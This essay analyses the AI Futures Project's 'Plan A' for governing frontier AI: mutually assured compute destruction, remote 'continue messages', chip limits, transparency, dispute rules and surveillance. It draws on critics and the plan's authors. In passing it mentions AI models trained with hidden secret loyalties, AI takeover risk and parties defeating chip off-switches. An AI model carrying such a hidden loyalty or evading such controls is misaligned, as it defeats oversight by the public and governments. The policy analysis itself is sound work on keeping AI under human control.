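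Governments could make a halt last longer by buying the most advanced chip factories and dismantling them. Anyone who left the agreement would then need years to rebuild the supply chain, so the halt would not depend on threats. But the same factories make chips for phones and laptops, so dismantling them would do harm well beyond AI. Hidden chips would also give their owner a bigger advantage. Half a million H100-equivalents hidden under a power station would be a minor project in Plan A, but the most powerful AI project in the world if other countries had scrapped their AI chips.

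### The alternatives beside MACD

| | Speed in stopping a breach | Reversibility | Effect of a false alarm | If one party cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACD | Hours or days after leaders decide | None | Both countries may lose most of their new compute, and a war may start | The other must sacrifice its own economy to punish it |
| Continue messages | An hour to a week after leaders decide, depending on the permission | High: chips restart when messages resume | Lost work, and danger to services without a fallback | Its chips stop, unless it has defeated the switch |
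| Joint site | Minutes, if either side's staff can stop the work | High, unless someone seizes the site | A pause and a dispute | It may seize the site or train secretly elsewhere |
| Limits on chip production | Slow: they can't stop a breach on existing chips | Moderate: new factories take years to build | Late deliveries | Its explosion takes months instead of hours |
| Full halt | No extra means of stopping a breach | High if the factories survive, low if they don't | An inspection | A secret project has no stronger legal rival |

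Of the five options, only MACD quickly and permanently removes a cheater's chips, but it is by far the worst if the alarm is false. A limit on production complements any of the others because it gives them more time to work.

Limiting growth would, however, delay the spread of continue messages, which a chip must keep receiving to stay on and which work best on chips designed for them. If the world's compute doubled every year, seven-eighths of it would be new after three years and could have the off switch built in. If factories could only replace a fifth of the existing chips each year, three-fifths would be new after three years. Governments that wanted both limited growth and continue messages would do best to send the new chips to the largest training sites first and scrap the ones they replaced.

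## Whether physical control of compute spreads power or concentrates it

An agreement about chips also determines who has a say in frontier AI. The AI Futures Project wants its Plan A, which includes mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), to spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Several critics expect the plan to concentrate power instead, because the American and Chinese governments would together control almost all the world's AI chips.

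### Who would have a say

| | Race with export controls | Plan A | Full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | Set the pace and keep their methods secret | Keep their customers but publish their methods | Sell only existing models |
| US government | Decides who may buy the best chips | Shares that decision with China | Shares enforcement with China |
| Chinese government | Controls companies that are short of chips | Can shut down new American compute | Shares enforcement with the US |
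| Host states | Can cut off or seize datacentres on their soil | Can do the same to much of the new compute | Have few new datacentres to host |
| Other countries | Mostly buy AI from abroad | Get chips, but only observer status | Fall no further behind |
| The public | Sees what companies choose to publish | Can read how companies train their models | Has roughly the say it has now |

The leading companies would lose the most under Plan A, because much of their advantage comes from secret methods. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the plan, predicts that they and much of the US executive branch would oppose publication. The Chinese government would gain the most, because it could shut down whatever the United States built next.

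Smaller countries start from a weak position. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that Europe, Japan and others could become permanently dependent on the United States and China. Chatham House, a British think tank, says a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change. Plan A would offer these countries datacentres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. But Astral Codex Ten calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says the deal could work without them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the plan's lead author, thinks they matter more than that because they own much of the chip supply chain, though he admits that his group was vague about how much power they would have. Their best time to bargain would be before they let the United States and China into their chip factories.

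### Catching up under a ceiling

In a race, the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead of the others. Under Plan A, governments would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it slowly, so companies that were behind would have time to reach it. Every developer would also have to publish its research, which would help those companies catch up.

Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, datacentres that train models would be separate from those that serve customers and would log their activity. Anyone could request almost anything in the logs except the weights and some of the data. Anyone could also buy time on the same chips and run experiments on unfinished models. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak out under this arrangement.

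The project expects that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes the alternative as a race involving one or two countries with about three big companies each.

MACD would protect this balance by making it dangerous for anyone to break away. Without that threat, the balance would be fragile, because the ten companies would be nearly equal only while the ceiling held. If the AI Futures Project is right about how much extra compute speeds up an intelligence explosion, a company with a quarter of the leader's compute would need about 2.6 years for one that took the leader a year.

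Publication would also make it harder to train a secret loyalty into an AI, such as a bias towards the company that made it or the president who regulates it. Kokotajlo compares this to food labels, which let people check what is in a product without trusting the manufacturer. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects power to be less concentrated under Plan A than under the other plans his group has considered, but he doesn't expect it to be less concentrated than it is today.

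Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A who works at an AI company, says that calling a ceiling a way to spread technology is like calling rent control a housing-supply policy. He argues that companies forced to publish their algorithms would have less reason to invent new ones. The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that it wants fewer new algorithms, because nobody can take one back. Krier is probably right about the incentive, but whether the effect is bad depends on how dangerous the missing inventions would have been.

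### Two governments acting together

MACD would discourage the United States and China from attacking each other's interests, but not from acting together against everyone else. Even when other countries had nearly half the world's compute, the two would still control the supply of new chips.

In the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one commenter argues that any plan for spreading power has a near-identical version that concentrates it in whoever carries out the plan, and that governments would always prefer that version. China, for example, might want Plan A without its privacy rules, and the United States might not object. The commenter thinks only a full halt avoids the problem.

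Kokotajlo answers that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would be much better than one global dictator. He accepts that spreading AI across several countries isn't enough, since a dozen chief executives and three presidents could still form an oligarchy.

Rivalry between the two governments offers some protection, but less than it seems. Business cartels often collapse because members secretly cheat and the others can't catch or punish them. Plan A would give the United States and China very good ways to catch and punish each other's cheating. Enemies have cooperated at other countries' expense before. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union backed a treaty that let five countries keep nuclear weapons and asked all the others to go without them. Most countries joined, partly because they too feared a world with more nuclear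 powers, but India refused and called the treaty discriminatory.

The public's main safeguard would be the published training records, which American and Chinese monitors would compile. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* concedes that this safeguard would fail if the two governments colluded to keep secrets. An obvious remedy is to add monitors from a country that neither government controls. Host states could ask for this as a condition of hosting, and it would cost very little compared with the datacentres.

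A compromise on publication could make collusion easier. If companies blocked full publication, the AI Futures Project would accept "filtered transparency", in which auditors from both governments see everything and the public gets reports that both governments have approved. The project considers full publication desirable but not essential to the deal. However, full publication seems close to essential for keeping power distributed, because filtered transparency would leave two governments knowing far more about frontier AI than anyone else.

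Kokotajlo acknowledges that neither version would stop a president who wanted to use AI to become a dictator. He suggests that the Supreme Court or a congressional committee should oversee the president's decisions about AI. Courts and legislatures could also use the published records as evidence, but only in countries where those institutions are independent.

### A dispute over a training method

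The two governments would disagree far more often than they colluded. The dispute mentioned earlier, which the AI Futures Project sets in 2031, is over a Chinese company's method for letting AI models keep learning on the job. Regulators test models before approving them for release, and those tests would reveal little about a model that kept learning afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is acceptable, while American regulators want to ban it.

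Every party would have options short of destroying datacentres.

| Party | What it could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Test the method on a few isolated chips | Rivals can read its results and overtake it |
| Chinese regulators | Require approval for everything the model learns | Much of the method's value is lost |
| US government | Impose tariffs, restrict chip sales, or withhold continue messages from the company's chips for a month | China can do the same in return |
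| Rival companies and academics | Repeat the experiments and publish any dangers | Rivals have a motive to exaggerate |
| The host state | Cut the site's power | It may lose the datacentre, or China's goodwill |
| Other countries | Refuse products that use the method | One small market matters little |
| The public | Protest, or vote for politicians who oppose it | Some governments can ignore them |

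Suppose the method is worth 5 units to China and the United States expects it to do 8 units of harm. A tariff that did China 3 units of harm would not stop China from using it. But the United States could offer a concession worth 6 units, such as a larger Chinese share of new chips. China would be 1 unit better off than if it used the method, and the United States would lose 6 units instead of 8.

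A payment like this can work whenever the objecting government fears a method more than the other government values it. It also gives a government that has been paid to stop one alarming research project a reason to start another.

If the United States expects only 4 units of harm while the rest of the world expects 10, the United States would not pay enough to stop the method, and other countries would have to organise payment or pressure on their own. China might then go ahead with the method even though it would do more harm than good overall.

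In the AI Futures Project's version, the two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to ban the method if the United States does too. More generally, countries would ban whatever a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", considered unsafe.

The blogger 1a3orn argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that this is only half a deal, because it has no procedure for settling disputes. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan's summary of the process as "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". 1a3orn asks whether the idea is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Agreements normally narrow what the parties can bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's rules do for trade disputes.

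Kokotajlo replies that his group debated how much structure to include and chose little. He would welcome a better procedure, but thinks that shared information and MACD would improve on the present situation even without one. He expects hundreds of American and Chinese officials to be in constant contact, as American and Soviet staffs were during the Second World War. That might settle most disputes quietly, but a government deciding whether to sign would not be reassured, because it would want to know what happens when the officials cannot settle one. It would also leave the decisions to the two governments that other countries have most reason to fear.

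### What decision rules would have to add

The most important rule may be the one that applies while the governments disagree. If a new method stayed banned until both approved it, either could block all progress. If it stayed legal until both agreed to ban it, the government that wanted it would have no reason to compromise. A temporary freeze would be a reasonable middle course. For 60 days, China could keep studying the method on a small number of chips but not use it at scale. The freeze would then lapse unless a panel extended it.

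Voting would give other countries a formal say, but small changes in the rules would matter a great deal. Suppose countries vote in proportion to their compute in 2040, when the United States would have 35%, China 20% and everyone else 45%, and that everyone else votes together.

| Votes needed for a ban | Who can pass one | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Any two of the three | China has as much influence as the US |
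| 60% | The others with either superpower | The others have a veto |
| Two-thirds | The US with the others | China's votes never matter |
| 90% | All three together | Each has a veto |

China would presumably reject the two-thirds rule, and the United States, which had 80% of the compute before the deal, might reject any rule that let others outvote it. Weighting votes by compute would also reward countries for building more of it, which would add to the compute overhang.

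Arbitration would avoid some of these difficulties. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a dispute could go to a three-member board, with one member chosen by each side and one independent. The board's opinion was not binding, and the procedure took at least 35 days before a complaint could go to the UN Security Council. That would be much too slow for an intelligence explosion, but fast enough for a dispute over a training method if a freeze applied in the meantime.

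The independent member would in effect have the deciding vote, and 1a3orn doubts that either superpower would give up that power. They might accept such an arrangement for a narrow question, such as whether a model still passes its safety tests after a month of learning. The treaty would also need a way to fill an empty seat if one side refused to cooperate. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

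Graduated penalties would need an upper limit as well as a list of steps. At the World Trade Organization, a country that wins a case can impose tariffs only up to the value of the trade it lost. An AI agreement might let the injured side withhold continue messages from one company for a week, then for a month, but forbid it to restrict any other site. China would then know that losing one dispute would not put all its compute at risk. Deciding what penalty fits would be hard, because nobody can measure a 2% increase in the risk of catastrophe the way accountants measure lost exports.

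### Surveillance and ordinary computers

Some critics fear that governments could not license AI chips without watching everyone's computer. Alexander answers that the rules would apply to chip factories, large buyers and datacentres. AI chips cost far more than a laptop or phone, so neither contains one. Linking many ordinary devices together to train a model works very badly. The largest training run so far on scattered computers reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used proper AI chips, not ordinary devices.

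He compares the rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and be inspected, which is a nuisance but has not created a police state. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation. If production of phones and laptops roughly doubled, governments might have to tax them or make manufacturers redesign the chips, but nobody would need a licence to own a phone or laptop.

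Alexander is convincing about ordinary computers, but 1a3orn's objection concerns what people send to datacentres. Plan A would let governments install taps on the cables there to check how the chips were used. If most work and much of private life involved AI, those taps could expose nearly everything.

The plan would let some AI services run without keeping records of what users typed. But 1a3orn points out that it caps this fully private use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, compared with 100 billion for use with no privacy protection. A middle category, which would keep only some records, would be capped at 100 million.

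The private share is tiny, but it would support more use than its size suggests, because only older and weaker models would qualify, and they need less compute. If each chip produced 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, 8 billion people could each have about 5,400 tokens a day. That is enough for a few thousand words of private conversation, but far too little to run a business or a political campaign.

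The AI Futures Project responds that the US government can already see what happens in datacentres if it wants to, and that the taps would let foreign governments and the public see it too. Alexander adds that companies already monitor conversations. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to report a user who later killed eight people in Canada, and the company decided against it.

These replies understate the change. A government that demands records from a company today usually needs a legal reason, and the company can refuse and go to court. Permanent equipment in the building would remove much of that obstacle. MACD would not protect privacy either, since China has no reason to risk its datacentres to stop Washington from reading Americans' messages.

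Kokotajlo has conceded that Plan A would still work reasonably well with a much larger share of private use. Governments could also send in a program that answered one permitted question about a person's data and then deleted itself. That would help only if someone outside the government could check which question the program had answered.

### Open weights and open research

After 2030, Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alexander considers this a real drawback but suspects such models may disappear anyway. Recent ones cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may not give away models that cost $10 billion. Governments may also ban them once they become good enough at hacking.

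The AI Futures Project would publish research but not weights, because stripping the safeguards from a finished model takes much less compute than training a new one. It argued that code and training data are easier to check for a hidden agenda than weights, which are numbers that people can't read directly. Some readers of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* disagreed, arguing that researchers already have useful methods for examining weights. A member of the project then acknowledged that most of the training data would be hidden from the public after all.

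Publishing model weights would spread power to thousands of smaller organisations, along with some criminals and terrorists, while publishing research would spread it among perhaps ten large companies. A university or a medium-sized company can run an open-weight model on its own chips, where no government can shut it off, but it would need billions of dollars and a licensed datacentre to use a published recipe for a $10 billion model.

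Alexander himself worries that a government might adopt the ban on open weights but drop the duty to publish research. It could also order foreign companies to block its citizens, and those companies usually obey. Governments could guard against the first risk by making the ban lapse automatically whenever publication stopped. Kokotajlo has said the plan could also work without the ban.

### Whether China would gain if the deal failed

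Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that Plan A would help China catch up in both compute and algorithms. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the new chips, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it has now. The AI Futures Project estimates that America's compute advantage would make its intelligence explosion five times faster than China's before the deal, but only about one and a half times faster in 2040.

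Destroying the new chips would restore the fivefold advantage, but not the American lead in algorithms. 1a3orn also notes that China already leads the United States in batteries, industrial robots, power plants and much else, which would help it rebuild faster. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. He does not consider the objection decisive, because he thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI taking over more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

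Kokotajlo agrees that sharing algorithms is a serious concession, and thinks it is one reason China might sign. The United States would keep more compute than China, and could demand a larger lead or something else in return. He also assumes that Chinese spies have already penetrated the American AI companies. If so, publication would give away less, although China would presumably still find public logs easier to read than stolen notes.

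Much of what Davidson dislikes would follow from any attempt to spread power. Published research that helps companies in France and India catch up also helps companies in China. Chips are easier to direct to particular countries, so the United States could insist on keeping ten times as much compute as China throughout the deal, with most of the remaining growth going to other countries. That would preserve its fivefold advantage in speed if the deal failed, but it would give China less reason to sign.
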